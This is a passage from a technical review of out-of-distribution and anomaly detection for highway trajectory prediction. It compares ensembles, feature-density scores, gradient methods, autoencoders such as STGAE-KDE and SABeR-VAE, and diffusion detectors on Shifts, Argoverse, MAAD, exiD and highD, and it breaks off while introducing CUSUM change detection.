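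Evidence that disagreement among predictors indicates an unfamiliar scene is mixed. Distelzweig and colleagues tested an ensemble of three different predictors on nuScenes, a city driving dataset, which they altered in four ways, such as deleting lane markings or parts of the observed tracks. In three of the four altered versions, the median epistemic uncertainty was above the upper quartile for the original scenes. A threshold at that quartile would flag a quarter of the original scenes and a little over half of the altered scenes in those three versions. The alterations imitate perception faults, so the result is only weak evidence about detecting unusual driving.

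Li and colleagues trained seven networks on drone recordings of urban intersections, roundabouts and merges, then tested them at new places. Epistemic uncertainty was low in most scenes there. The high values came mainly from cars approaching an exit at speed, and the training data had no exits and few cars above 10 m/s. Epistemic uncertainty correlated with speed at 0.71 in the new places, against 0.25 to 0.29 in familiar ones. This response to highway-like driving is sensible, but a simple speed threshold might have flagged many of the same cars.

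The networks in an ensemble can also disagree about ordinary driving. Li and colleagues give an example in which most cars in the training data follow both the lane and the traffic around them, so some networks may learn to rely on the lane and others on the traffic. At a merge where the lane and the traffic point in different directions, the networks disagree and a normal car looks novel. Li and colleagues changed the training to discourage this, and the share of forecasts at new places that missed the car's actual position fell from 10.3% to 6.9%.

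The opposite failure, in which an ensemble's networks agree on a wrong prediction, is more dangerous. It can occur because networks with the same design and data can share the same mistake. Chugh and Dorn used the disagreement within an ensemble to draw regions that should have contained a car's actual position 95% of the time. The regions contained it only 25% of the time with five identical designs and 42% with five slightly different ones, though the latter also differed in size, so variety may not be the only reason for the improvement. Adding aleatoric uncertainty raised coverage to 62%, and to 67% for the dropout version.

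Chugh and Dorn then corrected the regions with conformal prediction. They measured the errors on 685 held-out scenes relative to the predicted spread, and enlarged the regions until about 95% of those errors fell inside. Coverage on the test scenes rose to just over 95%. This works only if new scenes resemble the held-out ones, an assumption that OOD scenes break. The correction would not improve detection at a given time step, because it multiplies every scene's spread by the same factor and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

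Accuracy comparisons can make ensembles look better than they are. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes that its dropout and ensemble baselines produce 30 candidate paths per car. With so many candidates, one is more likely to lie near the actual path, which lowers minADE even if the uncertainty estimate is poor.

Evidential networks output a distribution over possible forecasts in a single pass, and a wide distribution indicates a lack of relevant data. *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Itkina and Kochenderfer, 2022) divides this uncertainty among the car's past behaviour, the road layout and the surrounding traffic, which could help engineers trace an alarm to its cause. However, when *probly* (2026) compared uncertainty methods on image recognition, evidential models were among the worst at separating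 unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

### Lane-change networks that limit their confidence

Ensembles can fail completely to detect out-of-distribution behaviour when a network has only a few inputs. Suppose three copies of the toy lane-change classifier place the boundary between keeping and changing lanes at sideways speeds of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 m/s. For a car drifting at 0.50 m/s, they give lane-change probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%. For the swerve at 1.5 m/s, which is outside the training data, all three give at least 99.9%. The copies disagree near the boundary, where the training data contain both manoeuvres, so their disagreement doesn't reveal that the swerve is unfamiliar.

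Huang and Barbu found this pattern with real lane changes. They extracted 2,848 from NGSIM and trained networks to predict whether a change would be cooperative or adversarial. The label depended largely on whether the change would force the car behind in the target lane to brake hard. The inputs were the distances and relative speeds of the cars ahead and behind in that lane. An ensemble of ten networks had an AUROC of only 0.189 for detecting artificial OOD points, so it was usually more uncertain about real traffic than about the artificial points.

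Their alternative was to change the network's last hidden layer. The new units calculate

$$f(x)=\max\!\big(\alpha(R^2-\lVert x\rVert^2-\lVert\mu\rVert^2)+2\mu^{\top}x,\;0\big)$$

where $x$ is the unit's input and training sets the centre $\mu$ and radius $R$. With $\alpha=0$ this is an ordinary ReLU unit. With $\alpha=1$ it becomes $\max(R^2-\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2,0)$, which is zero for any input further than $R$ from $\mu$. In the toy example, a unit with a centre of 1 m/s and a radius of 0.4 m/s would respond to a typical lane change but output zero for the swerve at 1.5 m/s. When all the units output zero, the network has no evidence for either class, and training can keep its confidence low there.

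The new network detected OOD cases with an AUROC of 0.991, and its accuracy on ordinary lane changes was 86.8%, against 87.1% for a standard network. But the OOD test used artificial cases rather than recordings of novel driving. Huang and Barbu drew random combinations of distances and speeds, then kept those that were further from the nearest real lane change than 99% of real lane changes are from their own nearest neighbour. A rule that measured the distance to the nearest recorded lane change would therefore have done almost perfectly too.

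Low confidence from this network is also ambiguous, since it may indicate either an unfamiliar scene or a familiar one in which some drivers would change lanes and others would wait. Huang and Barbu left distinguishing these cases for future work.

### Likelihood of internal features

Most trajectory predictors have two parts. An encoder turns the tracks and the map into a list of numbers, called features, and a decoder turns the features into forecast paths. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, score a scene by how common its features were in training:

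1. Train the predictor and freeze its encoder.
2. Run the training scenes through the encoder and collect 128 features for each vehicle.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell-shaped clusters, to these features.
4. During the drive, use the negative logarithm of the mixture's density as the OOD score.

For a feature vector $h$ and $C$ clusters with weights $\phi_c$, centres $\mu_c$ and covariances $\Sigma_c$, the score is

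$$s(h)=-\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}\phi_c\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

With one cluster and one feature whose standard deviation is 1, the score is 0.9 at the centre and 8.9 at a distance of 4.

Fitting the mixture requires no OOD scenes, but the researchers chose six clusters because that number gave the best AUROC on a validation set with labelled OOD scenes. A developer without such labels would have to choose the number another way. The method also depends on what information the encoder retains. If every car in the training data drove in the same direction, the encoder may have learned to ignore direction, and a wrong-way driver could have ordinary features.

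Wiederer and colleagues added a small network that estimates the forecast's error from the same features. They trained it on the errors the predictor makes on its own training scenes. A high mixture score suggests an unfamiliar scene, but a high error estimate may also come from a familiar scene that is hard to predict.

To test the error estimates, the researchers discarded forecasts one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the error of the rest. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.232 for the error network and 0.440 for the mixture. A perfect ordering would have scored 0.190 and a random one 0.536. The error network also did better on the OOD scenes alone, with 0.272 against 0.462. The mixture, however, was better at identifying which scenes were OOD. An error network is therefore worth testing as well when the aim is to catch bad forecasts,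 even though it has trained only on familiar scenes.

### The gradient of a forecast of the past

A forecast error would be a more direct sign of trouble, but it is known only afterwards. De Vita and colleagues get around this by forecasting something that has already happened. Their method, published in April 2026, works as follows:

1. Freeze the predictor's encoder and split each observed track into two halves.
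2. Stretch both halves to the lengths that the predictor normally uses.
3. Train a new decoder to forecast the second half from the first.
4. During the drive, compare its forecast with the second half, and calculate how sensitive the resulting loss is to the values entering the decoder's last layer.

The decoder outputs several possible paths with means $\mu_k$, covariances $\Sigma_k$ and probabilities $\pi_k$. If $X_2$ is the stretched second half and $h_L$ the input to the last layer, the loss and the score are

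$$\mathcal L_{\text{past}}=-\log\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(X_2;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),\qquad S=\lVert\nabla_{h_L}\mathcal L_{\text{past}}\rVert_2$$

The gradient $\nabla_{h_L}\mathcal L_{\text{past}}$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each value in $h_L$. A large $S$ means a small change to those values would change the loss a lot.

A simplified case shows how this differs from the loss. Suppose the decoder forecasts one position with standard deviation $\sigma$ and misses by $e$. Up to an additive constant, the loss is $\ln\sigma+e^2/2\sigma^2$, and the size of its gradient with respect to the forecast position is $|e|/\sigma^2$.

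| Invented scene | Error, *e* | Predicted spread, *σ* | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady driving | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | −1.1 | 5.0 |
| Busy merge | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Novel scene, overconfident decoder | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.6 | 8.0 |
| Novel scene, uncertain decoder | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The loss differs little between the busy merge and the overconfident forecast in a novel scene, but the gradient differs clearly. However, the gradient is smallest in the last row, where the scene is novel and the decoder has predicted a wide spread. The table shows only one influence on the full score, which also depends on the other outputs and the layer's weights. Still, the formula does not guarantee that novel scenes score higher.

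The method may also miss abnormal driving that is steady. A wrong-way driver at constant speed, or a work vehicle standing in a live lane, behaves the same way in both halves of the track. The score may rise if the decoder has learned from the map how cars normally use a lane, but the track alone is unlikely to raise it. Stretching also causes a problem on highways because it spreads the same distance over about twice as many time steps. A car at 120 km/h is then encoded as if it were travelling at about 60 km/h, unless the input also includes its speed.

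### Results on Shifts and Argoverse

The main published comparisons use Shifts and Argoverse, which contain mostly city rather than highway driving. The Shifts training set has 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather. About 27% of the 36,804 test scenes are OOD because they were recorded in other cities or in rain, sleet or snow. Each scene has 5 s of observed motion and 5 s to forecast.

| Score on Shifts | AUROC |
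|---|---|
| Reported confidence, single models | 51.8% and 52.8% |
| Reported confidence, ensembles of five | 50.9% and 52.1% |
| Error network (Wiederer and colleagues) | 52.3% |
| Feature mixture (Wiederer and colleagues) | 56.8% |
| Loss from forecasting the past (De Vita and colleagues) | 51.0% |
| Gradient of that loss (De Vita and colleagues) | 71.0% |

The ensemble results are weaker evidence against ensembles than they seem, because the scores average the members' reported confidence and do not isolate how much the members disagree. The comparison between the feature mixture and the gradient is more informative because both use the same trained predictor.

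The shift is also mild. The predictor behind the mixture had an average error of 1.03 m on familiar scenes and 1.23 m on OOD ones, with each forecast path weighted by its probability. Its inputs are tracks and maps without weather data, so a detector can detect snow only from how people drive in it. Many of the OOD scenes may not differ noticeably from familiar ones in these inputs.

Even so, an AUROC of 0.71 is far too low for an alarm. If the scores of familiar and OOD scenes follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 81%, and a threshold that flags only 1% of familiar scenes would catch about 6% of the OOD ones.

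The result also depended on where De Vita and colleagues measured the gradient. In this comparison, the AUROC was 71.3% at the last layer, 60.2% at the encoder's output and 58.7% across all the model's parameters. An autoencoder, which reconstructs the whole observed track instead of forecasting half of it, reached only 50.6% with the last-layer gradient.

De Vita and colleagues compared the gradient with three standard methods for finding outliers among the encoder's features. They ran the comparison on Argoverse, holding one kind of driving out of the training data at a time.

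| Removed from training | Best of the three other methods | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Tracks with a top speed above the median | 70.8% | 79.2% |

The turn filters removed much more than turns. They add up a measure of turning along each track, positive to the left and negative to the right. One filter removes every track with a total below 1 and the other removes every track with a total above −1, so both remove straight driving, which totals about 0. The total also grows with the square of speed. A 90-degree left turn totals about 1.6 at 10 m/s but 0.4 at 5 m/s, so the filter meant to keep left turns would discard the slow ones.

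Scores also varied more between training runs than they did on Shifts, and OOD scenes often had smaller gradients than familiar ones. De Vita and colleagues think training failed to converge after they removed so much data. A decoder that predicts wide spreads in unfamiliar scenes could also produce smaller gradients, as the last row of the earlier table shows. If OOD scenes score lower, an AUROC above 70% seems to require treating small gradients as a sign of novelty. A developer without labelled OOD scenes would not know to reverse the score.

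### Collision warnings in a highway simulator

De Vita and colleagues also tested their method in Highway, a driving simulator, on merging, crossing an intersection and driving through a roundabout. Only merging is a highway task. They trained the detector on 10,000 collision-free episodes, then tested it on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a crash. For the crash episodes, they used the detector's score from one second before impact.

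| Method | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 64.3% | 85.1% |
| Masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of the track | 99.9% | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| Isolation forest, a standard outlier detector | 99.1% | 67.9% | 91.1% |
| Gradient | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

The gradient method was clearly better at the intersection, but the merge was too easy to show which method is better on a highway. The comparison did not include a simple time-to-collision rule, which might also do well one second before a crash.

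A warning at that point would be of limited use at highway speed. An ego vehicle travelling at 130 km/h, one second from a stationary vehicle, would still hit it at about 97 km/h under full braking. The test also had as many crashes as safe episodes, so it does not show how often the detector would raise false alarms in ordinary driving.

### False alarms in busy but familiar traffic

As in the lorry scene, total uncertainty can be high in familiar traffic. In one scene from Li and colleagues, a car at 79 km/h was closing on a car about 21 m ahead in the next lane, travelling at 47 km/h. The model had plenty of similar training data but could not predict how the two drivers would interact. Dense motorway traffic produces many such scenes, so epistemic uncertainty is a better OOD score than total uncertainty, provided the ensemble estimates it well.

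A less obvious problem with feature density is that it can rank familiar scenes as more novel than unfamiliar ones. Suppose light and dense traffic are equally common in training and form two separate clusters of features. Dense scenes vary more, so their features have twice the standard deviation. With 128 independent features, a typical dense scene then scores 128 × ln 2 ≈ 89 points higher than a typical light one. An unfamiliar scene in light traffic, with every feature shifted by one standard deviation, scores only 64 points higher than a typical light scene, so the monitor would rank ordinary dense traffic as more novel.

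Measuring the distance to the nearest cluster in units of that cluster's own standard deviations would fix this example. The squared distance would be about 128 for typical scenes of either kind and 256 for the shifted one. Real features do not form such neat clusters, so a developer should also check false alarms separately in light and dense traffic.

A wide predicted spread can keep the gradient method's score low in a busy merge. But sudden braking in a queue may still raise the score if the decoder predicted steady speed with high confidence from the first half of the track. This can happen even though such braking is common on motorways and can be well represented in the training data.

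### Computing time and access to the model

The methods differ greatly in what they add to each prediction cycle and in how much of the predictor a developer must be able to change.

| Method | Extra work during the drive | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Four more predictors, or 400% more time if run in turn | Training data and the ability to retrain the predictor |
| Dropout with 20 passes | 19 more passes through one predictor | A predictor with dropout layers that can stay active |
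| Feature mixture and error network | 0.14 ms, or 5% more time | Encoder features, training scenes and recorded outcomes |
| Gradient method | 3 to 4 ms, including another encoder pass | The encoder and recorded tracks for training a new decoder |
| Huang and Barbu's network | A single pass with modified units | The ability to change and retrain the network |

The times for the feature mixture and the gradient method come from different computers and predictors, so they are only roughly comparable. Both fit easily into the 100 ms cycle that De Vita and colleagues use. Running the gradient calculation separately for each of eight neighbours would take 24 to 32 ms, though a graphics processor could handle several at once. Ensembles and dropout passes can also run in parallel, but this takes more memory or processing capacity. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest training a single network to imitate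 an ensemble, which would reduce the computing resources needed but require testing whether the imitation still works on unfamiliar scenes.

Access to the predictor's internals may matter more than speed. If a supplier delivers the predictor as a closed program that outputs only paths and probabilities, the developer cannot read its features, calculate gradients through it or switch on dropout. The supplier would have to build the score in, or the developer would have to train a separate model. Even with full access, every update to the encoder changes the meaning of its features. The developer then has to refit the mixture or retrain the extra decoder, and set the alarm threshold again.

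## Detection with models of normal highway driving

A developer who has no access to the predictor's internals can train a separate model on ordinary traffic and use it only for monitoring. The monitor raises an alarm when this model reconstructs or predicts another car's movement badly. These alarms indicate abnormal driving, which the predictor may or may not handle well.

### From prediction error to anomaly score

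An autoencoder compresses a track into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on normal traffic, it should rebuild common movements accurately and distort unusual ones. Other models forecast the next position, so they cannot copy the answer from their input. On MAAD, the simulated dataset of abnormal manoeuvres, a recurrent network that rebuilt tracks had an AUROC of 56.2%. A similar network that Chakraborty and colleagues trained to forecast the next position averaged 72.5% over ten training runs, though two of them reached only 45%.

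To score a moment in traffic, they run their model over overlapping windows of 1.5 s. They average each car's error at that moment over all the windows that contain it, then take the largest average:

$$\bar e_{i,t}=\frac{1}{|W_{i,t}|}\sum_{w\in W_{i,t}}\big\lVert X_{i,t}-\hat X^{(w)}_{i,t}\big\rVert,\qquad s_t=\max_i\,\bar e_{i,t}$$

Here $X_{i,t}$ is the movement of car $i$ since the previous time step, $\hat X^{(w)}_{i,t}$ is the forecast of that movement in window $w$, and $W_{i,t}$ is the set of windows.

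The table applies this to the cut-in from the first section and to a wrong-way driver, using three windows and invented forecasts. Both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the model receives ten positions per second. Movement along the road is positive in the lane's permitted direction.

| Car and model | Actual movement | Three forecasts | Errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, either model | 0.18 m sideways | 0, 0.02 and 0.04 m sideways | 0.18, 0.16 and 0.14 m | 0.16 m |
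| Wrong-way driver, model without lanes | −3.00 m along the road | −2.98, −3.00 and −3.02 m | 0.02, 0 and 0.02 m | 0.01 m |
| Wrong-way driver, model with lanes | −3.00 m along the road | 1, 2 and 3 m | 4, 5 and 6 m | 5 m |

If every other car has an error of 0.02 m, the three scenes score 0.16, 0.02 and 5 m. Without lane information, the wrong-way driver does not have the largest error in the scene. The training data for a model trained on both carriageways include thousands of cars moving 3 m per step in each direction, so the model cannot distinguish a wrong-way driver from a law-abiding driver on the other carriageway by movement alone.

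### The graph autoencoder STGAE-KDE

The detector that Wiederer and colleagues published with MAAD in 2021 has this weakness. Its name stands for spatio-temporal graph autoencoder with kernel density estimation, and it works as follows:

1. Cut the recordings into 1.5 s segments and describe each car by its movement from one position to the next.
2. Mix each car's values with those of the other cars, then combine them over time. This gives five numbers, or features, per car and time step.
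3. Train a decoder to rebuild the tracks from these features, then discard it.
4. Store the features of all the training segments. During the drive, estimate how densely they surround the new features $z$.
5. Average the density for each car over overlapping segments, and score the scene by its most unusual car.

With $n$ stored feature vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a smoothing width $h$, the density is

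$$\hat p(z)\propto\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The paper's formula takes the maximum of the density, which is high for normal driving, so anyone reimplementing the method has to reverse the sign first.

The mixing in the second step depends on how similarly two cars move. The link between them has a weight of one divided by the difference between their movements. In a scene with two cars, if one is 1 m/s faster, the difference is 0.1 m per time step and the weight is 10. After normalisation, 91% of each car's mixed values come from the other car. If the two cars approach each other at 30 m/s each, the difference is 6 m and the share is only 14%. Oncoming traffic therefore has the least influence when the detector assesses a wrong-way driver. The distance between the cars doesn't enter the calculation, which also makes tailgating harder to detect.

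Wiederer and colleagues raised the autoencoder's AUROC from 74.8% to 86.3% by scoring it with density instead of reconstruction error. But the density step gets slower as the training data grow. It took 6.9 ms with 100,000 stored vectors and 111.5 ms with a million. At ten positions per second, highD would supply roughly 15 million vectors, and each calculation would take about 1.7 s. Storing only a sample of the vectors solves this but slightly reduces accuracy.

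The averaging also causes a delay, because the encoder uses a whole segment at once and the last segment containing a given moment ends 1.4 s after it. A vehicle could act on the first segments alone, but the published results use the full average.

### SABeR-VAE and the permitted lanes

Chakraborty and colleagues added lane information in SABeR-VAE, short for Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder. It has five parts:

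1. Attention between vehicles summarises the positions of a car's neighbours within 45 m, giving more weight to the relevant ones.
2. Attention to permitted lanes does the same for up to three points on the map: the next 5 m block of road ahead, and the blocks to the left and right if the car may legally enter them.
3. A recurrent encoder reads the vehicle summaries one time step at a time and produces a latent state, a bell-shaped distribution over two numbers that describe the car's current behaviour.
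4. A learned linear operator moves this state forward by one time step, using the lane summary.
5. A decoder turns the new state into a forecast of the car's next movement.

Both attention parts use the same calculation. The network derives a query $q$ from the car's own movement, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each neighbour or lane block $j$. With $D$ numbers in each, the summary is

$$p=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt D)}{\sum_l \exp(q\cdot k_l/\sqrt D)}$$

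The weights $a_j$ add up to one, and blocks that the car may not enter get a weight of zero.

The operator in the fourth part is a Koopman operator, a tool for describing complicated motion as multiplication by a matrix in a suitable set of coordinates. It changes the mean $\mu_t$ of the latent state to

$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+K_t\,\mu_t$$

and updates the spread in the same way with a second matrix. For example, if $\mu_t=(1,\,0)$ and the first column of $K_t$ is $(-0.1,\,0.3)$, the new mean is $(0.9,\,0.3)$. A small network recalculates $K_t$ at every step from the current state and the lane summary, so the model can still represent nonlinear driving.

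The model is trained on normal driving, where cars follow the permitted lanes, so it predicts a wrong-way driver's motion poorly. In one MAAD sequence, a car crossed the central divider, its latent state jumped to the region for traffic on the other side, and its prediction error rose sharply. The rise in error does not depend on another car being nearby. This matters because two cars approaching each other at 30 m/s each would cover the 45 m attention range in 0.75 s.

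### Results on MAAD

These results date from 2021 and 2023, and there are newer detectors. MAAD is still useful because it separates the manoeuvres. All the trained models learned from MAAD's 80 normal training sequences, which Chakraborty and colleagues cut into about 6,300 windows. The simplest baseline assumes each car keeps a constant velocity.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC for abnormal driving | FPR@95 |
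|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 83.1% | 54.5% | 74.6% |
| STGAE, reconstruction error | 74.8% | 37.8% | 77.8% |
| STGAE-KDE | 86.3% | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| SABeR-AE, without random sampling | 87.2% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| SABeR-VAE | 87.0% | 65.5% | 57.7% |

Chakraborty and colleagues report that SABeR-VAE and its deterministic variant, SABeR-AE, improved AUPRC over STGAE-KDE by 18% and 25% in relative terms, or 10.3 and 13.8 percentage points. The 35% improvement in wrong-way detection is also relative, with AUROC rising from 73.2% to 99.3%, or 26.1 points.

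Overall AUROC hardly changed, and FPR@95 got worse. Even the detector with the best FPR@95 flagged half of all normal moments when it caught 95% of abnormal ones. AUPRC would be lower on a real road, where abnormal driving is much rarer than in MAAD. Detectors close to chance reached an AUPRC of about 15% on MAAD, which suggests that more than a tenth of the test moments were abnormal.

The results by manoeuvre are uneven:

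| Manoeuvre | Constant velocity | STGAE-KDE | SABeR-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way driving | 63.2% | 73.2% | 99.3% |
| Leaving the road | 88.7% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Skidding | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Staggering in the lane | 86.9% | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| Pushing another car aside | 91.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Obstructing another car by braking hard | 98.1% | 81.6% | 93.9% |
| Tailgating | 77.2% | 84.9% | 78.8% |
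| Aggressive overtaking | 91.8% | 93.2% | 77.9% |

SABeR-VAE did best where the road layout mattered most, but was much worse than STGAE-KDE at detecting aggressive overtaking. The constant-velocity rule, which needs no training, beat SABeR-VAE on four of the 11 manoeuvres. Attention between vehicles did not help by itself, as a recurrent network with attention but no lane information had an AUROC of 54.2%, compared with 72.5% for one with neither.

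The wrong-way result shows the value of a map more than that of a learned model, because a rule can catch the same driver by comparing the car's direction of travel with the lane's permitted direction. Both methods need an up-to-date map. If roadworks send traffic onto the opposite carriageway, an old map would make every diverted car look like a wrong-way driver.

Errors in the tracks that a vehicle estimates from its sensors are another obstacle. MAAD's tracks have no such errors. At ten positions per second, as in the earlier calculation, a position error of 5 cm is enough to mask full braking. A monitor on real tracks may need to compare positions further apart in time, which delays the alarm. The abstract of *Detecting the unpredictable* (2023), Chakraborty's thesis on the same work, calls access to pure trajectory data infeasible in real-world deployment, and the thesis also tests camera-based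 detection.

*A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (2022) replaced MAAD's racing simulator with real recordings from Argoverse and added abnormal manoeuvres to them. The resulting data are more realistic than MAAD's, but they cover city driving rather than highway driving.

### Searching exiD for unusual driving

exiD has no labels for abnormal driving, so researchers have to judge what a detector finds. In 2024, Sonntag, Vater and colleagues, in *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*, searched it with two autoencoders. They treated each of 50,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle and cut about 210 hours of driving into roughly 100,000 segments of up to 10 s. One autoencoder compressed each moment, including the lane markings and all vehicles within 50 m, into 64 numbers. The other compressed the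 sequence of moments into a single description of the segment. The score was the distance from this description to its tenth-nearest neighbour among the other segments.

Only about 15 segments scored above 0.35, or one per 14 hours of driving. Two of the top-scoring segments came from errors in the dataset, where one vehicle appeared to reverse at high speed and the tracking software had recorded another as two overlapping objects. Others showed real events, such as a lorry that abandoned its exit and drove slowly back onto the motorway, and a car that crossed several lanes and a solid line to stop on the hard shoulder.

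The researchers then showed 21 developers of automated driving systems videos of 15 high-scoring segments, excluding dataset errors, and ten random ones. The developers rated the random segments as mostly normal, while their ratings of the high-scoring ones were spread fairly evenly from normal to very unusual. The method therefore finds unusual driving more often than random selection does, but a high score alone is weak evidence of unusual driving. It is unknown how many unusual segments the method missed, because nobody labelled the rest of the dataset.

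A monitor in a vehicle would compare each new segment with stored training segments. The method is already useful offline because it can find tracking errors and rare manoeuvres before anyone trains a predictor on the data.

### Transformers and diffusion models

Newer work uses more powerful models of normal traffic. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) trains a transformer on NGSIM recordings from US-101. The model forecasts 2.5 s of driving for the ego vehicle and up to six neighbours. Each error combines the distance between the predicted and actual positions with half the error in speed, and the largest error in a scene is its anomaly score.

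This detector flagged 2,832 scenes. Of these, 388 were missed by both a time-to-collision rule and a standard outlier detector that used physical measures such as gaps and acceleration. In one of the 388, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked abruptly. The researchers set the expected share of anomalies in advance, so the number of flagged scenes does not show how many were dangerous. The detector's scores correlated only weakly with physical signs of danger, with rank correlations of 0.31 for harsh closing on another vehicle, −0.24 for minimum time to collision and −0.16 for minimum gap.

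Tracking errors may account for some of the high scores. Lyu and colleagues removed scenes in which a vehicle jumped more than 10 m between frames, but at ten frames per second even a 5 m jump implies a speed of 180 km/h, which is implausible in such congested traffic. The score is especially sensitive to such jumps because it uses the largest error in a scene. The full score also requires waiting 2.5 s to see what happens, so it is better suited to searching recordings than to raising an alarm.

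To train a diffusion model, the developer adds random noise to normal tracks, and the model learns to remove it in small steps. To check a new track, the monitor adds noise to it, lets the model restore it and measures the difference from the original. *Towards Physics-informed Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Trajectories* (2025) calls a track anomalous if this difference reaches a set threshold. Its tests used ships and city traffic, not highway traffic.

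If only 10 cm of noise is added, a 1 m swerve remains visible and the model may restore it faithfully, so the score stays low. Noise of 5 m hides even the car's lane, and the model may then restore an ordinary lane change as straight driving. Restoring the track in many steps also takes computing time. *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2025) avoids some of this computation by first checking whether a vehicle's apparent intermediate goal is normal and running the diffusion model only on tracks that pass.

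The most relevant recent comparison for highways is *Vehicle trajectory anomaly detection based on multi-level spatio-temporal interaction dependency* (Han, Bu and colleagues, 2026). It compares the paper's own detector, DSTGRU, with older methods and with DiffTAD, a diffusion model for vehicle tracks. DSTGRU is a recurrent network that represents short-term and long-term interactions between vehicles as changing graphs. The table gives AUROC on highD and in a separate test of three kinds of abnormal driving.

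| Method | highD | Slow car | Stalled car | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 53.3% | 41.8% | 1.5% | 83.2% |
| STGAE | 67.5% | 56.0% | 44.0% | 48.0% |
| DiffTAD | 80.3% | 86.4% | 70.5% | 85.4% |
| DSTGRU | 82.7% | 90.2% | 83.1% | 86.1% |

Both newer methods clearly beat STGAE, with DSTGRU first and the diffusion model second in every column. On highD, 89 of the 100 tracks that DSTGRU scored as most abnormal were abnormal by the researchers' labels. But its average precision was only 29.9%, so catching most of the abnormal tracks would also produce many false alarms.

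### Easy dangerous scenes and hard normal ones

A stalled car in a live lane is among the most dangerous hazards on a motorway, but its next position is easy to predict. The constant-velocity rule therefore gave nearly every stalled car a lower score than normal traffic, which resulted in an AUROC of 1.5%. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 98.5%, well above that of the best learned model. A rule that flags stationary vehicles in moving traffic would therefore be a sensible addition to any monitor of this kind. Steady tailgating is also hard to detect with models that use only movement data, because both cars may hold a constant speed.

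Normal driving can be hard to predict, as in the earlier example of a driver closing on a slow lorry. *Detecting Socially Abnormal Highway Driving Behaviors via Recurrent Graph Attention Networks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model allowing only one normal path could flag every lane change. The paper's autoencoder instead outputs a probability for each lane and a range of positions along the road, then flags tracks that are improbable under this forecast. A lane change with a probability of 20% would be considered far less unusual than one with a probability of 0.1%.

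Prediction errors can also point to the wrong car. If a car stalls and the driver behind brakes hard, the follower's movement is harder to predict than the stalled car's, even though the follower is reacting correctly. Hu and colleagues found that most of the existing methods they tested could identify an abnormal scene but did poorly at identifying the abnormal vehicle. A scene-level alarm may be enough to make the ego vehicle slow down, but choosing which car to avoid requires identifying the one that caused the disturbance.

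### Abnormal drivers and wrong forecasts

The ego vehicle's predictor can be accurate even when a monitor raises an alarm about another driver. If a wrong-way driver holds a steady speed and stays in one lane, a monitor with lane information gives the car a very high anomaly score, but a predictor that mainly extends recent movement may forecast its path to within a metre. That forecast is the ego vehicle's best guide for getting out of the way, so discarding it because of the alarm would make the situation worse.

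The predictor can also fail without an alarm. In the earlier example of the stationary work vehicle, the predictor kept forecasting that the vehicle would move off. A monitor that predicts only the next tenth of a second would correctly forecast almost no movement and give the scene a low score. Errors caused by a faulty predictor update can also go undetected, because the monitor's scores depend only on the traffic.

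A developer can test how often the monitor flags the cars that the predictor forecasts badly by running both models on the same scenes, recording the monitor's score and the predictor's error over the full horizon for each car, and calculating what share of the large errors the monitor catches. Training both models on the same recordings should increase this share, because driving that is rare in one model's training data is then rare in the other's. If the share is still small, a flag from the monitor can still justify keeping a greater distance from that driver, but the developer needs another way to detect bad forecasts.

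## Detection by tracking prediction errors over time

A vehicle can calculate the error in its forecast of another car's path once it has seen where that car went. A long run of large errors suggests that the predictor no longer fits the surrounding traffic, whereas a single large error means little because drivers sometimes do surprising things in familiar traffic. A monitor that detects such runs needs only the forecasts and the observed tracks, so it also works with a supplier's predictor whose internals are hidden.

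Statisticians call this task quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes it as watching a sequence whose statistical properties change at an unknown time, and detecting the change as soon as possible within a limit on false alarms. The field began in factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits, which made them slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past and current measurements. Researchers at Northeastern University have adapted his cumulative sum (CUSUM) method to trajectory prediction.

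### The CUSUM rule

Let $e_t$ be the prediction error at step $t$, $f$ the distribution of errors in familiar traffic and $g$ their distribution after a change. The log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell_t=\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}$$

is positive when an error is more typical of $g$ than of $f$. If the change came at step $k$, the evidence for it at step $t$ is the sum of the ratios from $k$ to $t$. The monitor does not know $k$, so it takes the value that gives the largest sum:

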